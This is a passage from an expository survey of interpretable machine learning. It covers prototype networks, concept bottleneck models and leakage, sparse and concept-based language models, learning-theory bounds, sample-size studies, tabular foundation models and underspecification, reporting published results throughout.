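In one example, a photograph of a clay-coloured sparrow scores 3.954 against the head of that species and 1.447 against the head of a Brewer's sparrow. These scores correspond to squared distances of about 0.02 and 0.31. A user sees the matching patch, the training patch it resembles, and the points it contributes.

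Chen and colleagues compared six backbones with and without prototypes on bird photographs. The prototypes changed accuracy by between −3.5 and +2.9 percentage points. Summing the scores of three ProtoPNets raised accuracy to 84.8%, close to the best networks of the time, but tripled the number of prototypes a reader has to look at. On 196 models of car, prototypes lowered accuracy by at most three points. Both datasets are small and specialised, and most of the bird results come from photographs cropped to the bird.

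The similarity scores are faithful in that the network computes its prediction from them. The pictures can still mislead, because people and the network may judge similarity differently. *This Looks Like That... Does it?* (2021) tested this with JPEG compression, which leaves traces that people barely notice. The experimenters compressed the training photographs of 100 species, trained a ProtoPNet, and then compared its similarity scores for compressed and uncompressed versions of the same picture. The scores were much lower for the uncompressed versions. The network had learned to match compression traces, and the displayed prototypes did not make this clear.

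That experiment planted the flaw deliberately, but prototypes also go wrong on ordinary photographs. *Personalized Interpretability* (2025) shows one that confuses a bird's head with its wing. It also measures purity, roughly how consistently a prototype's closest patches show the same body part. ProtoPNet's average purity on birds is 0.44 out of 1. ProtoPool, a later design, is more accurate but has a purity of 0.35, so good accuracy does not show that a model's prototypes are meaningful. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* (2025) found that ProtoPNet's prototypes mostly captured low-level image characteristics rather than object parts.

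Newer designs do better. PIP-Net trains its prototypes to match consistent parts, according to *OPAL* (2026). It came out best in the 2025 evaluation, although its consistency fell when the evaluators looked beyond each prototype's ten closest images. *Personalized Interpretability* lets users split a prototype that mixes different features into two. Splitting ten such prototypes raised their purity from 0.84 to 0.90 without reducing accuracy.

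### Concept bottlenecks

A prototype is a picture without a name, so a viewer has to guess what it stands for. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, start from names instead. Their model has two stages:

ŷ = f(g(x))

Here x is an image, g predicts a list of concepts that experts chose in advance, and f predicts the answer from those concepts alone. For a knee X-ray, g predicts ten features, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space, and f turns them into a grade for the severity of arthritis. The training images need labels for both the concepts and the answer, but new images need no labels.

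There are three ways to train the two stages. Independent training fits f to predict the answer from the true concepts, while sequential training fits it to predict the answer from g's predicted concepts. Joint training fits both stages at once by minimising the answer error plus λ times the concept error.

| Training | Knee arthritis (RMSE, grades 0 to 3) | Bird species (error rate) |
|---|---|---|
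| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Standard network, no concepts | 0.441 | 17.5% |

The bottleneck lowers accuracy by between 2.4 and 6.8 percentage points on about 12,000 photographs of birds, but does not lower it on about 36,000 knee X-rays. The X-rays are a favourable case because radiologists use the bottleneck's ten features to assign the grade.

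The main attraction is that a person can correct a concept and see the prediction change. If a radiologist sees that a supposed bone spur is a flaw in the image, they can set that concept to its true value and rerun f. Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections by filling in the true values. Correcting two of the ten concepts reduced the typical error on the knee task from over 0.4 to about 0.3. On the bird task, the model needed corrections to several groups of attributes before accuracy improved much, even though the simulated expert never made a mistake.

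Correcting the concepts can also slightly increase the error. This happened on the knee task when Koh and colleagues set λ to only 0.01, so that joint training put very little weight on the concepts. The numbers in the bottleneck still had names like "bone spur", but f had learned to use them for other information.

Concepts can reduce the number of images a model needs. On the knee X-rays, a sequential bottleneck trained on roughly 25% of the data did about as well as the standard network trained on all of it. The bottleneck needs fewer X-rays but more labels. For example, 1,000 X-rays with one grade each require 1,000 labels, while 250 X-rays with a grade and ten concepts each require 2,750. This is worthwhile where X-rays are scarce and a doctor has to look at each one anyway. On the bird images, the joint model was only slightly ahead of the standard network when data were limited.

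Koh and colleagues also analysed a simplified case in which every relationship is linear. With d inputs, k concepts and a very large training set, the independent bottleneck's excess error (its error beyond what noise makes unavoidable), divided by the standard model's, is at most

((k/d) σ_Y² + σ_C²) / (σ_Y² + σ_C²)

where σ_Y² is the noise in the answers and σ_C² the noise in the concepts. With ten concepts, 1,000 inputs and concepts a tenth as noisy as the answers, the ratio is 0.11/1.1, or 10%. If the concepts are as noisy as the answers, it rises to about 50%. The benefit therefore depends on having a short list of concepts that people can label reliably.

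A good list of concepts can also help a network avoid relying on irrelevant clues. Koh and colleagues pasted each bird species onto its own type of background for training, then shuffled the backgrounds for testing. The standard network had an error rate of 63%, compared with 48% to 50% for the concept bottleneck models. The researchers caution that an arbitrary list of concepts wouldn't necessarily help.

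### Hidden information in concept scores

The bottleneck is supposed to pass on only what the concepts say. But g usually outputs a score between 0 and 1 for each concept, and the exact score can carry extra information. Suppose that half of the knees with bone spurs have severe arthritis, and that g outputs 0.9 for the severe cases and 0.8 for the mild ones. A radiologist reads both scores as "bone spur present", but f can use the difference to tell the two groups apart. This is called leakage, and *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) defines it as

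I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

where c is the yes-or-no concept, ĉ is the score, and H is the remaining uncertainty about the answer y. In the example, knowing only that there is a bone spur leaves one bit of uncertainty and knowing the score leaves none, so one bit leaks.

*Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) demonstrates this with artificial datasets whose concepts reveal nothing about the answer. A bottleneck that used graded scores was still highly accurate, but rounding the scores to yes or no reduced accuracy to about 50%, which is chance. Ordinary accuracy checks can miss this leakage. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) compares pairs of models that predict concepts and answers about equally well but leak different amounts of information.

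A low leakage score can be misleading. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) scored leakage as how much more each predicted concept reveals about the answer than its true value does. The original design scored 0.052, and ProbCBM, a probabilistic version, scored 0.108. Another design, ECBM, scored only 0.002, but it predicts the answer from the image rather than from its concepts, so there was little reason for extra information to leak into them.

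Rounding the scores is a simple remedy, but the model loses any accuracy that came from the leak. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) warns that preventing all information from bypassing the bottleneck can greatly reduce accuracy in some cases. A list of concepts is rarely complete, and a network limited to the list has to ignore everything else in the picture. Other remedies may work better than rounding. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) finds strong leakage in an earlier design, the label-free bottleneck, but no sign of it in a new one that models how concepts depend on one another.

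### Language models with few connections

A neuron in a language model usually helps represent several unrelated things. Researchers call this superposition, and one explanation is that networks need to represent more features than they have neurons. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI tried to discourage it by limiting the number of connections. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind chatbots, on Python code. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 remained.

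To study one behaviour, such as whether the model closes a string with a single or a double quotation mark, the researchers removed every part the task didn't need by fixing it at its average value. The remaining parts form a circuit, which for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later component uses the first signal to locate the mark and copies the second to the end of the string. Across 20 simple tasks, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same overall performance.

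Gao and colleagues used one of these circuits to predict the model's mistakes. The model averages a signal for opening brackets over the preceding text to determine whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. They reasoned that a long list would dilute the average and make the model close too few brackets. Both the complete model and ordinary models of similar ability made this mistake. A picture of the inputs a network relies on rarely allows such a specific prediction, so this result is stronger evidence of understanding than a plausible label.

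Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They consider it infeasible to train the most advanced models this way. They chose three especially simple-looking circuits to interpret by hand, and each took about a day. The explanation of the bracket circuit leaves out most of the 283 connections between its six channels and the rest of the network. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) offers some hope of going further, since it finds that many single nonzero weights can be explained individually, far more than in ordinary models.

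### Steerling-8B

The company Guide Labs applied the concept bottleneck to a much larger language model. In February 2026 it released an 8-billion-parameter model, which Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026) calls the first interpretable model that can trace any word fragment it generates to its context, to human concepts and to training data. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, explain how it works. An automated system labelled over a trillion tokens (word fragments) of training text with more than 33,000 concepts, such as state elections or a formal tone. Just before the model's last layer, a concept module splits the network's internal state h into three parts:

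h = k + u + ε

The first part, k, is a weighted sum of vectors for the labelled concepts. The second, u, is a similar sum for roughly 100,000 concepts that the model learned without labels, and ε is the remainder. The last layer is linear, so the score of each possible next token is also a sum of three contributions, and users can break the first two down by concept.

This sum is always exact because ε is defined as the remainder. The same sum could be written for any network and any list of concepts, so its exactness doesn't show that the concepts explain the network's output. That depends on how large ε is and whether the concepts mean what their names suggest. A LessWrong post, also titled *Steerling-8B*, raises the similar concern that training the concept scores to match labels might make a model look interpretable even if the named concepts don't drive its decisions.

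Madsen and colleagues report that concepts account for 87.6% of the total size of the contributions. For example, if the labelled concepts add 4 to a token's score, the unlabelled ones add 3 and the remainder subtracts 1, the share is 7/8, or 87.5%. This figure includes the unlabelled concepts, so the labelled ones alone account for less. People can sometimes name the unlabelled concepts afterwards. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) describes one for British spelling and one for broken Unicode. Leaving out the remainder, ε, would raise the share to 100%, but the developers kept it because removing it harmed the model's abilities too much in tests.

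Attempts to control an early version of the model through its concepts had mixed results. Boosting a concept made it appear more strongly in the text than asking for it in the prompt did (1.07 against 0.91 on a scale from 0 to 2), but writing quality fell from 1.59 to 0.97. About a third of the concepts never became active at any boost strength. Madsen and colleagues blamed the lack of such interventions during training and added an intervention phase to a later stage.

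Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), a summary of the technical report, compares the model with others of similar size:

| Model | Training compute relative to Steerling-8B | Average score on seven benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 1 | 51.6 |
| LLaMA2 7B | about 2 | 48.2 |
| DeepSeek 7B | about 2 | 49.3 |
| LLaDA 8B | about 2 | 61.8 |
| OLMo 2 7B | about 4 | 67.3 |
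| Gemma 1 7B | about 5 | 60.4 |
| LLaMA3 8B | about 16 | 60.0 |

Steerling-8B beats two models that used twice the compute and is 10 points behind a third. The models also had different training data, so the table can't isolate the concept module's effect on performance. To measure that effect, Madsen and colleagues trained much smaller models with and without the module and concluded that it reduces performance by a small, fixed amount. Their fitted curves suggest that the gap narrows as models get larger, but they attribute this partly to the smallest models, where the concept module was larger than the rest of the network. The gap didn't grow in the range they tested. Applying this result to 8 billion parameters requires extrapolation, because the comparison has no model of that size without the module.

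### Comparison with a three-rule list

Anyone can work through the rule list for Broward County with a pencil, from a defendant's record to the prediction. None of the larger networks allows this. A user of ProtoPNet can add up the similarity scores but can't calculate one by hand from a photograph. The bird bottleneck ends in a linear formula with 112 attributes for each of 200 species, or 22,400 weights. In the knee model, f is a small neural network, and when Koh and colleagues replaced it with a linear formula, corrections by hand became less effective. Guide Labs describes Steerling-8B as "not a fully transparent model", since an ordinary transformer still computes the concept scores. The quotation-mark circuit comes closest to the rule list, but it covers only a single choice between two characters.

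The concept models give people an intermediate result to check. A radiologist who can't follow how g scores the concepts can still look at the X-ray and see whether the bone spur is there. This check is useful as long as the "bone spur" score reflects only the presence of a bone spur, but leakage can add other information to the score.

In *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc*, the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth argues that this problem is not limited to neural networks. His example is a small causal model in which the season affects rain and the use of a sprinkler, either of which makes the pavement wet and therefore slippery. The labels make the model look easy to understand, but replacing them with random strings wouldn't change the calculations. The same structure could also describe how room temperature and exercise affect sleep. Wentworth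 says that interpretability is about connecting a model's internal parts to things in the world, and that this connection is no easier to check for a node labelled "tree" than for a neuron that seems to respond to trees.

The argument applies well to prototypes and concept scores, which are learned quantities that people have labelled with a picture or a word. The JPEG experiment and the leakage tests both found labels that didn't match what the network computed. The argument is weaker against the rule list, whose inputs are defined outside the model. "Three prior offences", for example, refers to entries in a court record that a clerk can count. The output still needs careful labelling, because the list predicts new charges, which are not the same as new crimes.

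One reply to Wentworth accepts the point but calls the title too strong, because size matters. A method that solves a problem with five unlabelled parameters is clearly easier to understand than one that needs 5,000, but that advantage disappears when the comparison is between a trillion parameters and a quadrillion. Nobody can test the labels on Steerling's 33,000 concepts one by one, as a person could with five, and its developers used another language model to judge whether a sample of the labels fitted.

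According to another reply, probabilistic models will generally need about as many parameters as neural networks, with two exceptions. A small model is enough when people already understand the process well, as in a physics experiment, or when the data are so noisy that there is nothing more to extract. Noise is also the explanation given for why short rule lists do well on criminal records. Recognising a bird in a photograph fits neither exception, which helps explain why every image model described here still relies on a large network that nobody can interpret.

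## How much data each kind of model needs

A model can go wrong on new cases because its form is too restricted to describe the pattern, or because there were too few data to find the best model of that form. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor*, separates the two by writing the true error rate L of a learned model ĥ as

L(ĥ) = min L(h) + (L(ĥ) − min L(h))

where the minimum runs over every model h of the permitted form. The first term is the approximation error, which is the error rate of the best model of that form. The part in brackets is the estimation error, which comes from having to choose with limited data.

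Interpretable models are usually expected to do well on small datasets because a shortage of data adds less to their error than to that of more flexible models. In an invented example, noise keeps every model's error rate at 20% or more. The best three-rule list has an error rate of 24%, because its form adds four points. A list learned from 500 records has an error rate of 26%, because the shortage of data adds two more. For boosted trees, the form might add only one point and the shortage eight, for a total of 29%. With 50,000 records, the error from limited data nearly vanishes, leaving the trees at about 21% and the list at about 24%.

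### The cost of choosing among 16 million rule lists

Seldin's textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) derives a limit on how far training error can mislead. Take a single model that somebody wrote down before seeing the data. By a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that its error on n training cases falls short of its true error by ε or more is at most e^(−2nε²). If the program can choose from a set H of |H| models, the chance that this happens to at least one of them is at most |H| times as large. Setting that product equal to δ and solving for ε gives a bound that holds for every model in H at once, with probability at least 1 − δ:

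true error ≤ training error + √((ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

The bound holds for all the models, so it holds for whichever one the program picks. It assumes that the training cases are independent and come from the same population as the new cases.

A model might be a list of three rules, each using one of 100 conditions to predict yes or no, with a default prediction for everyone else. There are 200 possible rules for each position and two possible defaults, so there are 200³ × 2 = 16 million lists. With δ at 0.05, the margin is about 0.10 for 1,000 cases and 0.03 for 10,000. If there were only one list to test, the margin at 1,000 cases would be 0.04. Choosing among 16 million lists adds only six percentage points because the bound depends on the logarithm of the number of lists.

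The margin also applies in the other direction, which Sterkenburg calls a "what-you-see-is-what-you-get" guarantee. If the best list is wrong in 35% of 1,000 training cases, the analyst has good reason to think that no list of this form has a true error much below 25%. More data won't fix that, so a different form is worth trying.

### Why the bound is useless for a neural network

A network with 100,000 parameters of 32 bits each takes 3.2 million bits to write down, so there are up to 2^3,200,000 such networks, and ln|H| is about 2.2 million. With 10,000 cases, the margin is 10.5. Since an error rate can't exceed 1, the bound doesn't rule out any error rate. Reducing the margin to 0.10 would take about 111 million cases.

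The bound gives a number of cases that is always enough, whatever the data look like and however the program chooses among the models, so the network may need fewer than 111 million. With a huge class of models, a program can fit the training data perfectly and still predict new cases badly. In Seldin's example, a program predicts from a student's ID number whether their birthday falls on an even or an odd day. If it may use any mapping from IDs to answers, it can memorise every student in the training data, but it can only guess for the rest. If it has seen at most half of the students, its expected error is at least 25%, despite a training error of zero. A network of the same nominal size that has learned a simple pattern gets the same useless bound, because |H| is the number of available models, whichever one the program chose.

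A refinement fixes this by giving each model h a weight π(h) before anyone looks at the data. The weights act as a prior, a preference for some models over others. They must add up to at most 1, and ln(1/π(h)) replaces ln|H| in the formula. Equal weights of 1/|H| give the original bound. Otherwise, models with larger weights get narrower margins and models with smaller weights get wider ones.

Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, uses a prior that favours networks whose files compress well. For a compressed file of C bits, ln(1/π(h)) is at most C ln 2 + 2 ln C. If the network above compresses from 3.2 million bits to 10,000 after training, its margin with 100,000 cases falls from 3.3 to 0.19, which is loose but no longer meaningless. Wilson reports that such bounds are informative even for models with billions of parameters.

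Wilson argues that a soft preference for simple models is better than a ban on complicated ones. In one demonstration, he fits curves to three small problems using powers of x up to the 15th, penalising higher powers more heavily. On small samples, the penalty keeps the curve almost as simple as a quadratic. With more data, the curve uses the higher powers where they help. At every sample size, the penalised curve did at least as well as both a quadratic and an unpenalised 15th-order curve.

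Analysts rarely need these bounds in practice, because they can set some cases aside for testing. A trained network is a single fixed model, so 1,000 test cases give it the same margin of 0.04 as a rule list.

The formulas don't include readability. Sterkenburg points out that a class containing only a few very complicated models counts as simple. For instance, an analyst might use 1,000 local cases to pick the best of ten large networks already trained on other data. The margin is about 0.05, half that of the rule lists. A short formula can also belong to a class that is far too flexible. The curves sin(αx) have one adjustable number, α, but for any number of points, there is a set of that size that the curves can divide into yes and no in every possible way.

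### Simulations with events per variable

Medical statisticians have traditionally measured sample size in events per variable, which is the number of patients who had the outcome divided by the number of predictors. With ten predictors and an outcome that affects 20% of patients, 20 events per variable requires 1,000 patients and 200 events per variable requires 10,000.

Van der Ploeg, Austin and Steyerberg (2014), in *Modern modelling techniques are data hungry*, tested how much data five methods needed: logistic regression, CART trees, support vector machines, neural networks and random forests. They started with three groups of patients, who had head and neck cancer, traumatic brain injury or minor head injury, and copied the records to make populations of 17,000 to 26,000. They fitted each method to a whole population and used its predicted risks to generate new outcomes. They then trained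 all five methods on each set of outcomes, using samples of increasing size and repeating the training 100 times for each size.

Van der Ploeg and colleagues mainly measured optimism, the amount by which the AUC on the training sample exceeded the AUC on separate patients. For the brain injury patients, logistic regression needed 18 to 23 events per variable to bring optimism below 0.01. Random forests reached that level only when a random forest had generated the outcomes, and then they needed 163. For the cancer patients, logistic regression usually needed 55 to 127, while random forests reached that level in only one case, where they needed 850. They concluded that the newer methods may need over ten times as many events per variable.

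That conclusion is easy to misread, because a model with low optimism does not necessarily predict well. A random forest fits its own training cases very closely, which inflates its training AUC, but on separate patients the forests did about as well as logistic regression. CART trees had low optimism but predicted poorly. In the minor head injury group, when logistic regression generated the outcomes, the trees reached an AUC of only 0.56 on new patients, compared with 0.79 for logistic regression, and more data did not help. A tree is easier to draw than a logistic regression model, but it was the worse choice at every sample size.

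These simulations predate pretrained models for tabular data. Statisticians have also since moved away from a single sample size rule for all methods. *A general sample size framework for developing or updating a predictive algorithm* runs a separate simulation for each method, including penalised regression, random forests and boosted trees.

### Domain knowledge in place of data

Someone who knows that a risk can only rise with age can add a monotonicity constraint, which leaves the program fewer models to choose from. For example, there are 1,024 rules that assign yes or no to each of ten age bands, but only 11 of them never switch from yes back to no as age increases. With 100 cases and δ at 0.05, the constraint reduces the margin from 0.22 to 0.16. Without it, reaching 0.16 would take 184 cases.

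The saving grows with the number of variables. With ten age bands and ten blood pressure bands, there are 2^100 (about 10^30) possible rules, but only 184,756 are monotone in both variables. By this bound, the unconstrained program needs nearly five times as many cases for the same margin.

Altendorf, Restificar and Dietterich (2012), in *Learning from Sparse Data by Exploiting Monotonicity Constraints*, tried this with Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of how each variable's probabilities depend on others. For five public datasets, they used general knowledge, without looking at the data, to write down which variables influence which and in what direction. For example, heavier cars travel fewer miles per gallon. They then trained the networks on 1 to 50 cases. The constraints improved accuracy most on the smallest samples, especially those with fewer than ten cases. At nearly every sample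 size, the basic version of the method was about as accurate as the same network without constraints, or more accurate.

For one dataset, they wrongly assumed that older patients were less likely to survive after breast cancer surgery. In these 306 records, both the young and the old had a high chance of survival, and predicting the more common outcome for everybody did better than their network, even with 50 training cases. *What's the Price of Monotonicity?* (2025) similarly finds that in models of credit default, the constraints generally reduce accuracy only a little when they are right, but can reduce it a lot when they are wrong.

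Black-box models can use the same knowledge. According to *The Cost of a Physics Prior Is Bounded by the Ablation Gap* (2026), monotonicity constraints are a standard feature of the boosted-tree software that companies use. *DIM* (2025) penalizes ordinary deep networks when their predictions move in the wrong direction, and reports reductions in squared error of up to 30%. A bank with 500 past loans and a good idea of how income affects default can build that idea into either a scorecard or a neural network.

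### Pretraining and the October 2026 simulation

People can write down only a few such constraints, but pretraining gives a model a much richer prior. A tabular foundation model such as TabPFN-3.5 has processed millions of simulated tables before it sees the user's data. It still needs a lot of data, but most of it comes from its developers' simulations.

Ebrahim (2026), in *Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction*, tested how well this works for small medical datasets. The study used simulated patients because their true risks are known. With real patients, researchers see only whether the event happened, so they have to estimate calibration from noisy outcomes. Ebrahim registered the protocol, including the rules for calling one model better than another, on 8 October 2026, before the main run.

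Each simulated patient had six continuous and two yes-or-no characteristics. The 48 core scenarios combined the following settings:

- **Shape of the risk:** a weighted sum on the log-odds scale, smooth curves, interactions between variables, or a different, asymmetric scale.
- **Event rate:** 3%, 10% or 30%.
- **Training patients:** 200, 500, 1,000 or 3,000.

Ebrahim ran three foundation models on 150 to 200 repeated samples from each scenario, and five established methods on 500. The reference method was Firth logistic regression, which adds a penalty to ordinary logistic regression to keep the weights from becoming extreme when there are few events. A correction to its baseline makes the average predicted risk match the observed event rate. People can read it like any other logistic regression.

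The main measure was the average gap between a predicted risk and the true risk of patients who receive that prediction. If patients with a predicted risk of 20% have a true risk of 23% on average, the gap for them is 0.03. Two models counted as equivalent if the 95% interval for the difference between their average gaps lay within 0.01 of zero, or within 0.003 when the event rate was 3%.

| Compared with Firth regression, 48 scenarios | Equivalent | Better | Worse | Inconclusive |
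|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN-3.5 | 44 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Mitra-v2 | 44 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| TabICLv2 | 40 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

All the wins came with training sets of 200 patients and a 3% event rate, or about six events. In those cases, TabPFN-3.5 reduced the average gap by 0.005 to 0.008. With 200 patients, a GAM was the worst of the eight methods, with gaps of 0.043 to 0.053, compared with 0.018 to 0.040 for Firth regression.

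The GAM's failure is a clear case of estimation error. In the scenarios with smooth curves, it was the only established method that could represent the true risk exactly, yet it came last. It had up to 27 coefficients to estimate, compared with nine for logistic regression. The study did not include an EBM, which fits its curves differently from the smooth-curve GAM tested here.

The equivalence margins are so wide that even an oracle that predicted every patient's true risk was rated merely equivalent to Firth regression in 12 of the 48 scenarios. Sample size made more difference than the choice between the two leading models. With 3,000 patients and a 10% event rate, the gap fell to between 0.006 and 0.009 for Firth regression and to about 0.007 for TabPFN-3.5.

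Even 3,000 patients were often too few to pass a stricter test, which required the average predicted risk to be nearly right and the predictions to be neither too extreme nor too cautious. Firth regression, TabPFN-3.5 and Mitra-v2 passed in 63% to 83% of samples at event rates of 10% and 30%, but in only 35% to 50% at an event rate of 3%. Ebrahim therefore argues that foundation models are not a shortcut to calibration.

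A fixed grid of scenarios can favour one method by accident, so Ebrahim also drew 1,000 random designs with 4 to 30 predictors and 150 to 4,000 patients. The foundation models outperformed Firth regression by more than 0.01 in 25% to 38% of these designs, mostly those with small samples and many predictors, and did worse by that much in none. These results matched the core scenarios poorly, predicting a larger advantage for the foundation models at 200 patients and small losses at 3,000 that the core scenarios did not show. The core scenarios, which had eight predictors, may therefore understate what pretraining adds when a table has many columns and few rows.

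In an exploratory test on stroke patients, TabPFN-3.5's estimated gap for deaths within 14 days was 0.024 smaller than Firth regression's with 200 patients, but almost the same with 3,000. No model predicted well when the event rate differed between the training patients and the new ones. Adjusting the predictions with data from 500 local patients removed most of that error, but data from 100 patients removed less of it.

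### The strength of the prior

Firth regression is readable and TabPFN-3.5 is a black box, yet they had nearly the same calibration in most scenarios. The GAM, which is also readable, did much worse than either on small samples. The two successful models share a strong prior. Logistic regression assumes that each variable changes the log-odds at a constant rate, which leaves only nine numbers to estimate. TabPFN-3.5 can represent curves and interactions, but its pretraining makes it less likely to infer them from a few cases. With 200 patients and a 10% event rate, Firth regression's predictions were clearly too extreme, while TabPFN-3.5's tended, if anything, to be slightly too close to the average.

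The assumption behind logistic regression takes one sentence to state, so a doctor can object to it, but nobody can read TabPFN-3.5's prior in the same way. A setting that users may not notice can also harm calibration. TabICLv2's developers set it to divide its scores by 0.9 before turning them into probabilities, which makes the probabilities more extreme. With 3,000 patients and a 10% event rate, it passed the stricter calibration test in 8% to 13% of samples, but in 62% to 71% when Ebrahim changed the setting to 1. The fault was simple to fix, but a user would have had to check the predictions against outcomes to find it.

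### Black boxes as teachers of small models

An analyst can use a black box to help build a readable model. In the knee X-ray bottleneck, which needed only about a quarter of the images, a network supplies named features to a smaller model. A black box can also help choose the training cases.

Ghose and Ravindran (2019), in *Interpretability with Accurate Small Models*, first showed that a small model can improve when it is trained on a different mix of cases from the one it will be used on. In their example, a CART tree with at most five levels of splits had an F1 score of 64%. F1 combines the share of predicted positives that are right with the share of actual positives that the model finds. After a program searched for a better mix of training cases, without using a black-box model, a tree of the same depth scored 72%.

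In *Learning Interpretable Models Using an Oracle* (2019), Ghose and Ravindran add a black-box teacher, which they call an oracle. The procedure has four steps:

1. Train an accurate model of any kind, such as boosted trees, and record how uncertain it is about each training case.
2. Draw a sample in which a case's chance of selection depends on that uncertainty. Seven adjustable numbers describe the relationship.
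3. Train the small model on the sample and measure its accuracy on separate cases that keep the original mix.
4. Adjust the seven numbers and repeat, keeping the best small model.

On an artificial dataset, this raised the F1 score of a five-level tree from 0.63 to 0.77, while the boosted trees scored 0.84. Choosing only the most uncertain cases often gave worse results than learning the relationship. The teacher and the small model can also use different inputs. In one application, a recurrent neural network that read whole sequences helped train a tree that used only short strings of characters.

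The benefit disappears once the small model can grow beyond a certain size. Ghose and Ravindran argue that CART's step-by-step search wastes much of a small tree's capacity, and that a better sample steers the search towards more useful splits. A five-level tree could have 32 leaves, but CART's had far fewer. If their explanation is right, a program that searches for the optimal tree might get much of the improvement without a teacher. In *Data Selection*, Ghose (2022) compares the method with specialised rivals on three tasks and finds that it makes decades-old techniques competitive. In one task, where small trees describe the groups found by a clustering program, CART went from clearly the worst method to a rank between two newer ones, on datasets he had picked because CART was known to do badly on them.

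None of this adds information when the teacher learns from the same records as the small model. It gets more out of a restricted form, but it can't make up for having only six events. A teacher with outside knowledge might be able to. In *Talking Trees* (2025), the language model GPT-5 builds a decision tree from a table, and the user can say in plain words which variables should only raise or only lower the prediction. The trees followed these instructions almost perfectly. A language model could also propose the directions itself, and a doctor could check the list line by line, although the breast cancer example shows that a plausible direction can still be wrong.

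An analyst could transfer more of a pretrained model's prior to a GAM by using a model such as TabPFN-3.5 to predict risks for thousands of synthetic patients, then fitting the GAM to those predictions. The GAM would no longer have to be fitted to a handful of events, but it would reproduce the pretrained model's errors and miss any interactions it had no terms for. Ebrahim's simulation did not include a GAM trained this way.

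## Finding requirements that nobody wrote down

An analyst can add a constraint to a model only if somebody thinks of it. People who commission a model usually want many things they never state, for instance that it shouldn't send patients home because similar patients did well in intensive care. Rudin's claim that interpretable models expose faults is largely about such requirements.

### Incompleteness and uncertainty

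Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, argue that people need interpretability when the problem statement is incomplete. For example, developers might build a clinical system to control cholesterol without considering how likely patients are to keep taking their pills. The system could then do very well on its stated objective and still disappoint the doctors who use it.

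Doshi-Velez and Kim distinguish incompleteness from uncertainty. An estimate of a missile's position is uncertain, but engineers can quantify the uncertainty and calculate with it, as they can with the estimation error from a small sample. Incompleteness produces an error that nobody has quantified and that more cases of the same kind don't reduce. For example, records from a million patients wouldn't correct a cholesterol program whose objective ignores the pills.

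Their other examples include safety, since nobody can list every situation in which a complex system might fail, and discrimination, since developers may not think of a bias until they see it. Two clear goals, such as privacy and accuracy, can also conflict in ways that people have to settle case by case.

On this view, a system doesn't need to be interpretable if its mistakes have no serious consequences or if people have studied and tested it thoroughly. People can also check a formally defined requirement, such as some kinds of privacy, without reading the model. Interpretability should therefore matter less as people write down more of what they want. Doshi-Velez and Kim call explanations one way of making the gaps visible, which leaves open whether other ways work better.

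### Equal test scores, different behaviour

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) describe a related problem in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that perform about equally well on held-out data from the same source as the training data. These models may behave very differently on other data, and the held-out test gives no reason to prefer one over another.

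Their simplest example is a standard epidemic model with two unknowns, the transmission rate β and the number of days D a person stays infectious. Early in an outbreak, infections grow at a rate of about β − 1/D, so the early data determine only that difference. A β of 0.3 with a D of 5 and a β of 0.15 with a D of 20 both give growth of 0.1 a day. But by the standard formula for the peak, about 6% of the population is infected at once in the first case and 30% in the second. The pair that the fitting program returns depends on where its search starts.

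This model is easy to read, which didn't prevent the problem but does help with the solution, because an epidemiologist may know from studies of patients that nobody stays infectious for 20 days. Linear models can be underspecified too. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 of them to predict eye pressure from genes, each using different members of groups of nearly interchangeable genetic variants. The models did about equally well on British test subjects but varied much more on non-British ones, and how well a model did on the British subjects was a poor guide to how well it did on the others.

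For neural networks, they changed only the random seed, which determines a network's initial weights and other chance elements of training. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a common image classifier, on the ImageNet collection of photographs. Accuracy on ordinary test photographs averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions, it averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. Other changes to the photographs had less effect. Altering the brightness, for example, gave a standard deviation of 0.3 points.

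Pixelation is one example of a stress test, an evaluation that checks a specific requirement. D'Amour and colleagues describe three kinds:

- **Stratified tests** compare a model's performance across subgroups, such as people with different skin types.
- **Shifted tests** use data that differ from the training data in a known way, such as photographs from a new camera.
- **Contrastive tests** change one thing about an input and check whether the output responds as it should.

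Ten networks for diagnosing eye disease from photographs of the retina also varied more on a new type of camera than on the ordinary test set. Two of them had almost the same calibration on the four familiar camera types but clearly different calibration on the new one. A hospital that bought one of these networks could not have known from the ordinary test results how well calibrated it would be on the new camera.

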